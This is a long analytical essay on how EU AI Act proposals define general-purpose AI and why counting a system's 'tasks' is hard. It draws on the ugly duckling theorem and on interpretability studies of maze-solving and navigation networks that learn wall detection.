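# A range of valuable tasks as the test for general-purpose AI

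## What a definition of general-purpose AI has to separate

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that people can use for many different purposes. Large language models are the best-known kind. The same model can translate a letter, write a computer program and explain a tax form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform a variety of tasks, whereas other AI specialises in one function or domain. The opposite is a narrow (sometimes "fixed-purpose") system, which developers build for one task or a few closely related ones, such as reading number plates.

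Law needs a sharper contrast than everyday talk does, because once a legislature places duties on the makers of general-purpose AI, every company has to know whether its product counts. A definition can be over-inclusive, covering things it should leave out, or under-inclusive, leaving out things it should cover. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "task". A task is a kind of problem, defined by its inputs, the outputs someone wants and a standard for judging them. In translation, for example, the inputs might be English sentences and the outputs French ones, with a bilingual reader judging the result. Read loosely, though, the word also covers skills a program learns in order to produce its result, so a maze solver that has learned to detect walls would already have two tasks. In 2023, as part of the debate over the EU's AI Act, Siméon Campos and Romain Laurent proposed a definition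 built on "a range of distinct valuable tasks". The word "valuable" offers a way to discount skills that nobody wants for their own sake.

That argument also involves a distinction between models and systems. A model is the trained network. A system combines a model with other components such as a user interface, according to *General-purpose AI* by Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency. The European Union's final AI Act defines general-purpose models separately from AI systems, for legal certainty according to its *Recital 97*, but the proposals up to 2023 mostly refer to systems.

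### Systems without an intended purpose

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, trace the draft's design to EU product-safety law, under which a product's intended use determines the rules it must meet. One of their examples is geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. Manufacturers have to follow different standards depending on whether they sell the fabric for roads or dams.

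The Commission applied this approach to AI. Article 3 of the draft defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider (roughly, the company that develops it or puts it on the market) intends and describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An annex listed the purposes that made a system high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, assessing students and examining asylum applications. The intended purpose also determined how the provider had to test a high-risk system and how accurate the system had to be. Testing did not need to go beyond that purpose. Boine and Rolnick suggest that for a program that sorts résumés, a check for bias against protected groups might be enough.

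By the time the draft appeared, companies were already selling AI that had no purpose in this sense. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model, to predict the next word in a text. Developers then fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of a particular job) to translate and write computer code. GPT-3's purpose depends on the customer. So no one could use the Commission's list to classify it, or the testing rule to decide how much testing was enough.

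### The Council's wording

The Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate legislation, made the first attempt at a fix. Its 2021 text, drafted under the Slovenian presidency, described general-purpose systems as "able to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples included translating, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognising speech or images, and generating video or audio. The text added that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Because the duties in the draft depended on a system's intended purpose, the label in effect exempted systems from them. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread that reproduces the passage, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, one early commenter remarked that the exclusion seemed wide enough to cover every commercially relevant AI system.

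The French presidency changed course and attached requirements to a new definition, which the member states discussed on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The negotiating position that the Council settled that December defined a general-purpose system as one that the provider intends "to perform generally applicable functions" and that may be used in "a plurality of contexts" and as a part of other AI systems. It gave much the same examples as before. Some of the rules for high-risk systems would apply to a general-purpose system that could be put to a high-risk use, but the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) left the details to a later implementing act.

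Critics mostly objected to the breadth of this definition. It lists speech recognition, so a system that only recognises speech could count as general-purpose. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, thought the wording might even cover linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. That seems right, because fitting a line is a simple form of pattern detection and people do it in every field. According to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, Alexandra Belias, who managed international public policy at DeepMind, recommended further criteria, such as the range of tasks a model can perform.

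Others liked the breadth of the Council's definition. The *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023) called it "a step in the right direction" and argued that the Act had to cover a range of products well beyond chatbots if it was to last. I think much of this disagreement is about what the category is for. If the aim is to make suppliers of any widely reused component share responsibility for it, then an object-detection service that a cloud company rents to any customer belongs in the category, and the Council was roughly right. The same service should stay out if the aim is to single out systems whose uses nobody can list in advance.

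### Four rival definitions

The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, kept the Council's list of functions and added the condition that the system must be able to have "multiple intended and unintended purposes". In its example, a program that spots signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose, a program that finds potholes in pictures of roads has another, and an image recognition system that can do both has two quite different purposes. This condition excludes the plain speech recogniser, unless serving different customers counts as having different purposes. Someone could argue that it does, for instance, because a hospital and a court may both want dictation software.

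Mozilla's *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (2022), by Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, describes general-purpose AI systems as "without a specific intended purpose". Such systems can serve many purposes, including some that the original provider neither foresaw nor declared. Gahntz and Pershan were explaining the drafts then in circulation, but Uuk and colleagues list their description as a definition in its own right. Gahntz and Pershan also noted, without objecting, that those drafts would cover the object-detection models of the big cloud companies. The definition is weak as a legal test because the provider writes the statement of purpose, so a company could declare a purpose for its chatbot and argue that the chatbot falls outside the category.

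Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, writing for the think tank CEPS in September 2022, defined these systems by how developers make them. Their definition, which Uuk and colleagues quote, covers systems trained on "especially large datasets to perform many tasks" and therefore well suited to more specific tasks through transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned on one problem for another. This describes GPT-3 well, but it ties a legal category to one technique and would exclude a system that achieved the same breadth another way.

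In April 2022, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society proposed measuring generality directly. His preferred definition counts a system as general-purpose if it scores above an unspecified percentage on an EU test suite for generality, run by a "European Benchmarking Institute". As a stopgap, he suggested that a system qualify if one can reasonably foresee that it will carry out a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, say ten or more, without substantial modification. Neither version requires guessing a provider's intentions. But the EU had no official list of tasks, and whoever wrote one would have to make most of the hard decisions.

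### Tasks as the unit of generality

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and four co-authors started from a more basic problem, namely in what respect a system might be general at all. Their *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a working paper of October 2022 that a journal published the following year, distinguishes four dimensions:

- Ability is the broad category of process a system is capable of, such as language, vision or reasoning.
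- Domain is the sector of the economy in which people use it, such as health care, education or defence.
- Task is a specific type of problem. "Processing text" is too vague to be one, but summarising a text is a task, and so is labelling data.
- Output is the particular result: an essay, an image, the moves in a game.

A system can be narrow in one dimension and general in another. An image classifier is narrow in task and ability, and probably in output, but general in domain, because companies in many sectors can build it into their products. Driving a car is a single complex task that may call for many abilities. So a lawmaker who counts domains will call the image classifier general-purpose, and one who counts abilities may have to call a self-driving car general-purpose too. Some policy definitions instead distinguish task-specific from general-purpose AI by whether a system produces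 content or predictions, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025).

Gutierrez and colleagues chose "task" as the basis for their definition. They regard tasks as the building blocks of what AI systems achieve, and a task can sit inside one ability and one domain or cut across several. They also see tasks as a constant basis for comparing systems, however unusual the outputs. Finally, they wanted to avoid the word "functions", which they found twelve times in the draft Act with meanings that ranged from the objective of a system to the role of a person. The point about comparison is the most useful of these for a regulator, but it assumes that people can agree where one task stops and the next begins, and the paper gives examples but no rule for deciding this.

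They also distinguished capability, which is how well a system does something, from generality, which is how broadly and evenly that competence spreads across tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was highly capable but very narrow, while a system that was mediocre at a great many things could count as very general. A definition based on generality therefore will not, on its own, pick out the most powerful systems.

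Under their definition, a general-purpose system "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks" (the range requirement), including some "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained" (the untrained-task clause). The intuition is that developers choose a narrow system's tasks before training it, but choose a general-purpose system's tasks afterwards. The definition therefore excludes image classifiers, however many industries use them. It also excludes a voice assistant assembled from separate models, as long as each model does only the job its developers trained it for.

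### What Campos and Laurent changed

Campos and Laurent proposed an edited version of this definition in 2023. As Uuk and colleagues quote it, it covers systems that "can accomplish a range of distinct valuable tasks", again including some "for which it was not specifically trained". According to Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023) in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, the differences are that Campos and Laurent deleted "be adapted to" and "intentionally" and added "valuable".

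Omitting "intentionally" hardly matters, because it would change the outcome only for a task that developers had specifically but unintentionally trained a system to do, and such cases must be rare.

Dropping adaptation matters much more. According to Triguero and colleagues, Campos and Laurent thought that testing what a model can be adapted to do leaves too many degrees of freedom. Their example was BERT, a language model that developers commonly fine-tune for a single job. Once someone has turned BERT into a specialised translator, it cannot easily do anything else and poses little risk, but a test that counts every possible adaptation could still class it as general-purpose.

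The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of proteins as general-purpose because people can adapt them to other problems, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new cyclic peptides. Under the Campos and Laurent wording, which deletes adaptation, these models would have to qualify by what they can do unadapted, and some might not. It is also unclear where adaptation starts. Uuk and colleagues use the word both for retraining a model and for just showing it a few examples in the prompt. If prompting counts as adaptation, the deletion would exclude much of what makes a language model general. The definition does not settle this, but the sensible reading is presumably that a model accomplishes a task as it stands if it is only prompted, and not if it is retrained.

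Triguero and colleagues attribute the edits as a whole to a concern with safety and risk, but give no separate reason for adding "valuable". Under the earlier wording, the maze solver's wall detection could count as a second task, and one it was not trained for. With "valuable" in the definition, wall detection no longer counts unless somebody wants it as a finished product.

Triguero and colleagues prefer the broader definitions. They accept the point about safety but argue that a term confined to the riskiest models would not help the research fields that work on more general AI. That is a fair complaint for a researcher classifying methods, but it has less force against a statutory definition, which is meant to narrow the field.

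### What a wrong classification costs

For *AI Act Impact Survey*, Liebl and Klein (2022) questioned 113 AI start-ups in six EU countries between mid-October and mid-November 2022. They showed respondents a definition close to the Council's, centred on the phrase "able to perform generally applicable functions", and asked whether their own system was general-purpose. Of the 112 who answered, 45% said yes. Uuk and colleagues report that another 13% were not sure, and complain that the draft gave no clear criteria for inclusion or exclusion.

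I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The sample is small compared with the roughly 1,600 AI start-ups that one count found across Europe in 2019. Liebl and Klein did not control for how well respondents knew the Act, and about a third had not familiarised themselves with it beforehand. The organisations behind the survey promote AI businesses and were openly alarmed by the draft. Nobody checked the answers against the products, so the 45% measures how companies read the definition, not how many had built something like GPT-3. Still, close to half of a mixed group of start-ups, some with products for a single industry, placed themselves in a category that legislators wrote with the largest models in mind, so the definition probably covers many systems it was not meant to cover.

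An overly broad definition can impose compliance costs on companies that it should have left out. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that a firm of 50 people without a quality management system would spend between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and bring one high-risk product through assessment. This is only a rough guide here, since the assessment did not consider general-purpose AI. Björn Hovstadius of AI Sweden told Liebl and Klein that the mere risk of a general-purpose label puts investors off. Including narrow systems could also weaken the rules. Uuk and colleagues want these systems kept out so that the procedures for general-purpose ones can be robust without burdening the makers of simpler, more predictable products.

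A definition that is too narrow shifts the burden from the model's developer onto other people. Mozilla describes a hypothetical company that fine-tunes another firm's text model to summarise writing samples from job applicants. This is a high-risk use, so under the Commission's draft the company that adapts the model takes on all the provider's duties. It cannot fulfil them, because it has no access to the data or design documents behind the original model. The original developer has those but does not know that anyone is using its model in recruitment. If the law does not classify the model as general-purpose, no one who could test it properly is required to, and the applicants bear the risk.

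Which mistake is worse depends on whether the label removes duties or adds them. Under the Slovenian text of 2021 it removed them, so an overly broad definition let systems escape. Once the Council attached duties to the label, a broad definition also imposed them on start-ups, and developers had a reason to stay just below any threshold the law might set. Uuk and colleagues warn that companies could deliberately fail a test of generality or limit the number of tasks. How easy that would be depends on how the law counts tasks, and none of the proposals except Moës's unwritten list provides a way to count them.

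## Why a loose notion of task lets almost any program in

Suppose a law defined a general-purpose system as one that can do many tasks. Unless the law also defined what counts as one task, it would exclude almost nothing, because nearly any program's work can be divided into thousands of tasks.

### What a task consists of

*Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), a paper on method in language-processing research, describes two ways to specify which outputs a task calls for. People can describe the outputs in words ("the output must be a translation of the input") or supply a dataset of examples. Neither fully specifies the outputs, because the description relies on a prior understanding of "translation" and the dataset covers only the cases in it.

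Test designers also have to turn the standard for judging into an explicit rule. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), a language for writing tests of AI programs, builds each test from a specification of inputs and outputs, a dataset with the expected answers, and a scoring function. One can then write a task as a triple (X, t, s), where X is a set of inputs, t gives the wanted output t(x) for each input x, and s is a rule that scores the system's output against t(x). When many answers are acceptable, as in summarising, t(x) can be a set of outputs and s can be a human judge.

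Deciding whether a system "can do" a task also requires a pass mark. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but only poorly. The scoring rule matters too, because a program that prints "healthy" for every patient is right 99% of the time about a disease that affects one person in a hundred.

This definition is precise but very permissive, because X can be any set of inputs and t can be any function. Every program therefore does at least one task perfectly, namely the task whose target outputs are the ones that program produces. The types of input and output also don't determine which task a program is doing. As Daniel and colleagues point out, a program that turns text into text could be translating, summarising, rewriting or answering questions, so the author of a test has to state the task.

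### Three ways to multiply tasks

A program that does one useful job can gain tasks in at least three ways without becoming any more useful.

One way to multiply a program's tasks is to split its inputs, for example by counting translating letters and translating menus as separate tasks. Formally, this replaces the input set X with a part of X and changes nothing else. A program with n possible inputs has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of inputs, so ten inputs give 1,023 tasks. In *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation*, prepared for the European Commission, Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter (1995) avoided this by calling a task plus a subject area an "application", so that translating weather reports and translating airline enquiries are two applications of one task. This convention is sensible, but it does not suit every case. The Future of Life Institute counted spotting skin cancer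 and spotting potholes as different purposes, although both are image recognition, and few people would object.

Transforming a program's output also creates new tasks. If a program computes f(x), it also yields g(f(x)) for every simple function g. A speech recogniser that produces a transcript also yields the number of words, the transcript in capitals, and whether the caller mentioned a refund. A pass mark does not exclude these derived tasks, because whenever f(x) equals the target t(x), g(f(x)) equals g(t(x)). So if the score is the share of exact matches, the program scores at least as high on the derived task as on the original. It often scores higher, because g can discard details that the program got wrong.

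How general a program looks also depends on the level at which its task is described. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a social media platform that uses a language model to translate messages. The model's use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (a token is a word or a piece of one, and the model writes by predicting one after another). The model looks specialised if its use is described as next-token prediction, since that is all it does. It looks very general if its use is described as social media, but by the same reasoning basic encryption software should count as even more general.

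Crouch and colleagues ran into the same problem with a hypothetical neural network that analyses sentences. Someone who builds language software out of modules would say the network performs three tasks: analysing word forms, parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) and interpreting the meaning. The network's designer might reply that these are not genuine tasks, because no separate component carries them out. Crouch and colleagues therefore separated the structure of tasks from the structure of the system, so that evaluators could apply several task structures to the same system. This helps evaluators compare systems, but it also means that one system can have more than one task count.

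El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, roughly the functions in its programming interface, and leaving out internal steps. They concede that this is not fully rigorous. In a legal test, it would also let providers influence the count, because they design the interface. A company could split one function into fifty, or sell a chatbot through a single function that accepts any text. The chatbot would then count as specialised, although its users can ask it for almost anything.

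### Counting the tasks of a house-price formula

Uuk and colleagues worried that the Council's wording might cover linear regression, and an invented example illustrates how a loose notion of task has the same effect. Suppose an estate agency fits this formula to past sales:

price in euros = 40,000 + 2,500 × floor area in square metres + 15,000 × number of bedrooms + adjustments for district and type of dwelling

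The formula gives €270,000 for an 80-square-metre flat with two bedrooms in a district where both adjustments are zero. Most people would say that the formula does one task. A lawyer who wanted to count more tasks could argue as follows.

| Step | What the lawyer counts separately | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Estimating a price | 1 |
| Split the inputs | Ten districts, each with three types of dwelling | 30 |
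| Transform the output | Price in euros, price in dollars, a 3% agent's fee (€8,100 for the flat), a 20% deposit (€54,000), the tax band, and whether the price exceeds €250,000 | 180 |
| Redescribe the job | Computing a weighted sum, valuing property, supporting mortgage lending | 540 |

The lawyer could claim many more tasks. If any combination of the 30 groups of dwellings can be the set of inputs, there are 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible sets. If "Is the price above €100,000?" is a task, then so is the same question about €100,001, and there are 900,000 such questions from €100,000 to €999,999.

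The untrained-task clause in Gutierrez and colleagues' definition does not exclude the formula. The agency fitted it only to sale prices in euros, so the deposit and the tax band count as tasks nobody specifically trained it for. If "task" is read loosely, the formula satisfies both halves of the definition.

Surely no court would accept a count of 540. But a judge who counts one task here is relying on a view about which differences matter, and that view is not part of the phrase "can do many tasks". Judges could reasonably disagree in harder cases, such as the program that finds both skin cancer and potholes.

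### The ugly duckling theorem

Logic cannot settle which tasks belong together, for instance by counting how many properties they share. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 with the ugly duckling theorem. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* sets out the proof carefully.

A predicate is anything one can truly or falsely say of a thing, such as "is white". People can build new predicates from old ones with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose there are n most specific descriptions, and each thing fits exactly one of them. Every predicate then amounts to a selection of these descriptions joined by "or", so there are 2ⁿ predicates. A predicate that is true of two things with different descriptions must include both descriptions, and it may include or omit each of the other n − 2. For any two such things, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are therefore true of both, 2ⁿ⁻² only of the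 first, and 2ⁿ⁻² only of the second. By this count, an ugly duckling and a swan have as much in common as two different swans.

The same arithmetic applies to tasks. Four tasks, such as translating letters, translating menus, playing chess and spotting potholes, can form 16 different classes, including the empty one. Translating letters and translating menus occur together in four of these classes, and so do translating letters and playing chess. It is reasonable to call "working with text" a real kind of task and "translating letters or playing chess" an artificial one, but doing so gives some classes more weight than others.

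Watanabe came to the same conclusion. According to *Four Cubes* (2020), he held that one has to weight predicates before calling two objects similar.

Blumson shows that several ways of banning the artificial predicates fail. If we admit only predicates that are true of something, any two different things still share one third of the predicates that apply to either. If we admit only the most specific descriptions, different things share none. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and", as long as something has them, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". His view implies that each thing has only one property, so again no two things resemble each other.

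Blumson prefers to give properties weights, with a property formed with "or" never weighing more than its parts. This would stop "translating letters or playing chess" from outweighing "translating letters". It doesn't settle how heavily "works with text" should count, and philosophers disagree about whether weights reflect how natural a property is or how much it matters to people.

The weights could instead come from mathematics. In *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, Imafuku (2025) weights each predicate by the length of a computer program that generates it, so simpler predicates count for more. An adjustable parameter controls how strongly length matters, and at one extreme the ugly duckling result returns. A regulator could make little use of these weights, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job and a short program may not be useful to anyone.

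Money is easier to measure, but weighting uses by their financial value can evidently still pick out the wrong systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as "general" if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They read this as counting uses weighted by financial value, and object that Google's advertising system would then probably be more general than a language model.

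The theorem concerns resemblance, not the number of tasks a program performs, and the inflated totals for the house-price formula do not depend on it. It matters for counting because, with equal weights, every pair of different tasks has the same number of properties in common, so "distinct" cannot just mean "having few properties in common". The theorem does not imply that all tasks are one task, since the proof assumes that the things it compares differ. It also does not imply that every choice of weights is equally good. Once a legislature has chosen its weights, some tasks can be much more alike than others.

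*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) discusses a related result about performance, the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average across all possible problems if every problem is equally likely. The problems people actually face are not equally likely. Chollet concludes that a system is general only relative to a chosen scope, and that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". A legal definition can still use a scope that is subjective in this sense, as long as the scope is public and reasonably stable.

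### What the word "distinct" removes

Gutierrez and colleagues, like Campos and Laurent, ask for distinct tasks, which does rule out duplicates. For example, O*NET, an American database of occupations, has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. Uuk and colleagues suggest that one broader category could cover both. They want distinct tasks to overlap as little as possible and to be abstract enough to be meaningful.

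Crouch and colleagues offer something close to a test. In their view, two descriptions pick out the same task if they meet two conditions:

- A fairly trivial change of form converts one kind of input into the other, and likewise for the outputs, even if some information gets lost.
- The inputs and outputs play basically the same part in similar larger jobs.

Under this test, the house-price formula does the same task whether it gives prices in euros or dollars, and whichever district the house is in. Its total falls from 540 tasks to one, or perhaps two or three, since a price used in a mortgage decision arguably plays a different role from one in a property advert. So the requirement that tasks be "distinct" is most of what keeps linear regression from qualifying.

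According to *It Takes Two to Tango* (2023), language researchers use "task" both for a format and for a skill, so their usage doesn't draw a sharp boundary around a task. Summarising by copying out key passages and summarising in new sentences are different formats, but they arguably draw on one skill. Many researchers treat the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, as a test of common sense, but it also tests the skill of linking words that refer to the same thing.

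Existing collections of tasks don't help much either. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that researchers mostly assemble tests of "general" ability from whatever is easily available. They compare these tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world and has rooms such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall.

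A more serious problem is that sub-skills can be distinct from the main task. Suppose a translation program parses each sentence before translating it. Parsing produces a diagram of the sentence's grammar, which no trivial change of form can turn into a French text. The diagram and the text also have different uses in larger jobs. Parsing and translating are therefore two tasks by the test above, even though the user wants only the French text. The maze solver also performs two tasks, because mapping the walls is distinct from finding a route.

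Crouch and colleagues called a task "user-visible" if its input and output both matter directly to the user, and "user-transparent" otherwise. They added that the same task can be either, depending on the user. Translation may be a hidden step for someone who searches documents in several languages and only wants the facts in them. The word "distinct" doesn't capture this difference, because it describes how tasks differ from one another without reference to the user.

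### The missing theory of tasks

In 2016, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argued in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* that the field lacked a theory that would settle such questions. An aeronautical engineer can change the wind speed or descent angle in a simulation and understand how the change affects the aircraft. AI researchers had no comparable way to relate one task to another, so they could not easily compare results from, say, board games and question answering.

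Thórisson and colleagues wanted a theory that would let researchers compare tasks, describe them more or less abstractly, estimate the time and energy they need, measure their complexity, break them into subtasks, and construct new ones. A legal count of tasks would most need the ability to compare tasks and break them into subtasks.

Their own sketch starts from a world of variables and rules for how they change. A problem consists of a starting state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid, and a task is a problem assigned to an agent. In one example, a vehicle starts at position 2 with 10 units of energy and must get past position 10 before time 5, with some energy left. Adding friction, wind or hills produces harder tasks from the same family.

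Thórisson and colleagues hoped to measure how far apart two tasks are, for instance by comparing the share of all possible action sequences that would succeed in each, though they said no theory of this kind existed yet. Such a measure would help a regulator, but someone would still have to decide how far apart two tasks must be to count as distinct. The approach also suits driving better than translation, because they deliberately based it on physical quantities.

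Some of the later work comes from the same circle in Reykjavik. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework for building test tasks out of modules and scaling them up. *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, Belenchia's 2020/21 master's thesis, co-supervised by Thórisson, covers tasks that require an understanding of cause and effect. Talevi's thesis (2023) covers the uses and requirements of a task theory, along with the "intricacy" and difficulty of tasks.

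*Benchy* takes a more practical approach. It uses a shared register of tasks and records subject area and language separately from the task, so translating menus and translating letters count as the same task. It is harder to stop people from transforming a program's output to make it count as another task. In the first version, the compiler checks only whether a program has the right form for its declared task. "Classify" requires a single output from a fixed list, while "extract" has no special requirement. The house-price formula could therefore pass as "extract" when it returns a price and as "classify" when it returns a tax band.

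A better register could close that gap, and a complete theory of tasks might make a register unnecessary. In either case, wall detection would still count as a separate task for the maze solver, because detecting walls and finding a route are different tasks.

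## How a maze solver learns to detect walls without being trained to

A programmer could write a wall detector into a maze-solving program by hand. A legal definition is harder to apply to a neural network that learns to detect walls even though its developers rewarded it only for reaching the exit. Wall detection is then a sub-skill, a skill the network learns because it helps with the task its developers train it on.

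### How a reward for arriving produces a wall detector

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained "blind" agents to find their way through virtual copies of real houses. An agent's goal is a point such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It has no camera or collision sensor. It receives only the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading, its last action, and a signal that the goal is close.

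The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts its network according to a numerical reward. The reward had two parts:

- Stopping at the goal earns 2.5.
- Any action other than stopping earns the reduction in the remaining distance, in metres, minus 0.001.

A forward step down a clear corridor towards the goal therefore earns 0.249. A turn earns −0.001, and so does a step that a wall blocks completely. The formula has no term for walls. They affect the reward only because the simulator measures the distance along the shortest walkable route.

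An agent collects more reward if its network detects when it is stuck against a wall. An agent that keeps pushing against the wall loses 0.001 at every step, while one that turns and walks around it soon earns reward again.

The network starts with random weights, so at first any such signal is faint. Suppose that some internal number u happens to be slightly higher after a blocked step. In simplified form, the training algorithm changes each weight θ that feeds into u in proportion to

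A × (∂ log π / ∂u) × (∂u / ∂θ)

Here π is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and A is how much better the outcome was than the network had predicted. The middle factor is zero if the agent's choice does not depend on u, so this term does not change a signal that has no influence on behaviour. If a high u makes turning more likely, and turning works well after a bump, the update raises u after bumps. If moving forward works well in open space, the update lowers u there. As the values of u in the two situations move further apart, u becomes more useful for choosing actions, which strengthens the signal further. Wijmans and colleagues ran this process for about 2 billion steps in 483 virtual environments.

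The argument does not guarantee that the network will learn to detect walls, because it may find an easier way to earn the reward. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents of the same design in a single environment with fixed coordinates. These agents memorised the shortest routes, which they followed with 99% efficiency, and never learned to follow walls. In a new environment, their success rate was 0%. So whether a sub-skill appears depends on what the training requires as well as on the goal.

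### Visible walls and inferred walls

Many maze-solving networks receive the walls as part of their input, which might be a picture of the whole maze or a text that lists every pair of squares with an opening between them. Such a network only has to carry that information to the place where it chooses a move.

The blind agents have a harder job because they have to compare their last action with the change in their position. If an agent tried to move forward and its coordinates stayed the same, it hit something. The agent in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it in a 10 × 10 maze, so it can see nearby walls but has to remember the rest. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 mazes that were new to it.

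A researcher can conclude more from finding walls inside a network if the walls were not in the input, because the network must then have computed them. If the input already contained them, finding them again a few layers later is not very surprising.

### How researchers look for a hidden skill

The usual procedure has four steps. Researchers run the trained network and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers h, together with a label from the simulator such as "the last step hit a wall". They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

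p(collision) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, while the network stays frozen. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

The third step is a control, such as running the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. The raw-input control is useless when the input plainly marks the walls, because a probe could detect them there perfectly. In that case, the evidence must come mostly from the fourth step, in which the researchers alter the signal and check whether behaviour changes as they predicted.

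In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues carried out all four steps on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. They probed the network for two facts about each square: the side from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes had only 160 weights but predicted both facts far better than probes on the raw board did.

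Bush and colleagues then used the probes to steer the network. They built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's weights to the activity at a few squares. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for walking routes and 56% to 81% for box routes, depending on the layer. Adding random weights of similar size worked on average 28% to 34% of the time for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes, although these results varied widely between sets of random weights. The sub-skill here is planning rather than wall detection, but few studies of navigation networks have tested a signal this thoroughly.

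### Collision units in the blind agents

The blind agents reached their goal in 95.1% of test journeys through unfamiliar houses, while agents without memory almost never did. The successful agents spent most of their time near walls and followed them round obstacles, even though their reward favoured quick routes. Wijmans and colleagues suspected that the agents could locate obstacles only by bumping into them, so they looked for a collision signal.

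A linear probe on the agents' 3,072 memory values detected whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on new data. Ten of those values were enough for 96% accuracy. A plot of these ten values showed four groups: one for collisions, one for forward steps without a collision, and two for turns.

Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a weak control because a probe that always answered "no collision" would also beat 50% if collisions were rare in the data. An untrained network would have been a better control, since even random weights preserve some information about recent positions and actions.

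They did use that control for a related skill. They used a separate decoder to draw the floor plan from an agent's final memory, then measured the overlap between the drawn and real plans as a share of their combined area. The score was 32.5% with memories from trained agents and 12.5% with memories from untrained ones. They also copied one agent's final memory into a second blind agent trained to use such memories. The second agent's routes were 85.0% efficient, compared with 62.9% for the first agent, and it did equally well on the way back. Its efficiency was 13 points higher than with an empty memory or one from an untrained network.

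Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They guess that sighted agents have simpler ways to solve the problem. This fits the single-environment result, since in both cases an easier solution seems to have kept a sub-skill from developing.

They did not alter the ten collision units to see whether the agents would stop following walls. Jin and Jia came closer to such a test with their own agent. They disturbed the parts of its memory that best matched the shape of its routes, which doubled the length of its paths and halved its success rate. But those parts relate to whole routes rather than to walls in particular, and damage to a memory can hurt navigation for many reasons. So there is good evidence that a collision signal exists, but only indirect evidence that the blind agents rely on it. The indirect evidence is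 still fairly persuasive, because it is hard to see how an agent could follow walls it cannot see without somehow registering contact with them.

### Networks that receive the walls as input

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mazes written as text. The text for each maze lists the openings between squares in random order, then the start, the exit and the shortest path. The networks learn by predicting the next item rather than from a reward, but the logic is much the same, since a predicted path that goes through a wall does not match the correct one.

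Ivanitskiy and colleagues used a linear probe for each possible wall to reconstruct mazes from the larger network's activity at a single point, the marker that opens the path. Although this network evidently encoded the walls, its paths sometimes crossed them. In one test on 6 × 6 mazes, 99.2% of its paths reached the exit, but only 84.0% crossed no walls, so at least 15% must have reached the exit by crossing a wall.

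Ivanitskiy and colleagues did not alter the signals, but several of them did in a later study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They replaced the probes with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features for individual openings between squares. When they switched on the feature for an opening that a maze did not have, the network could draw its path through the wall.

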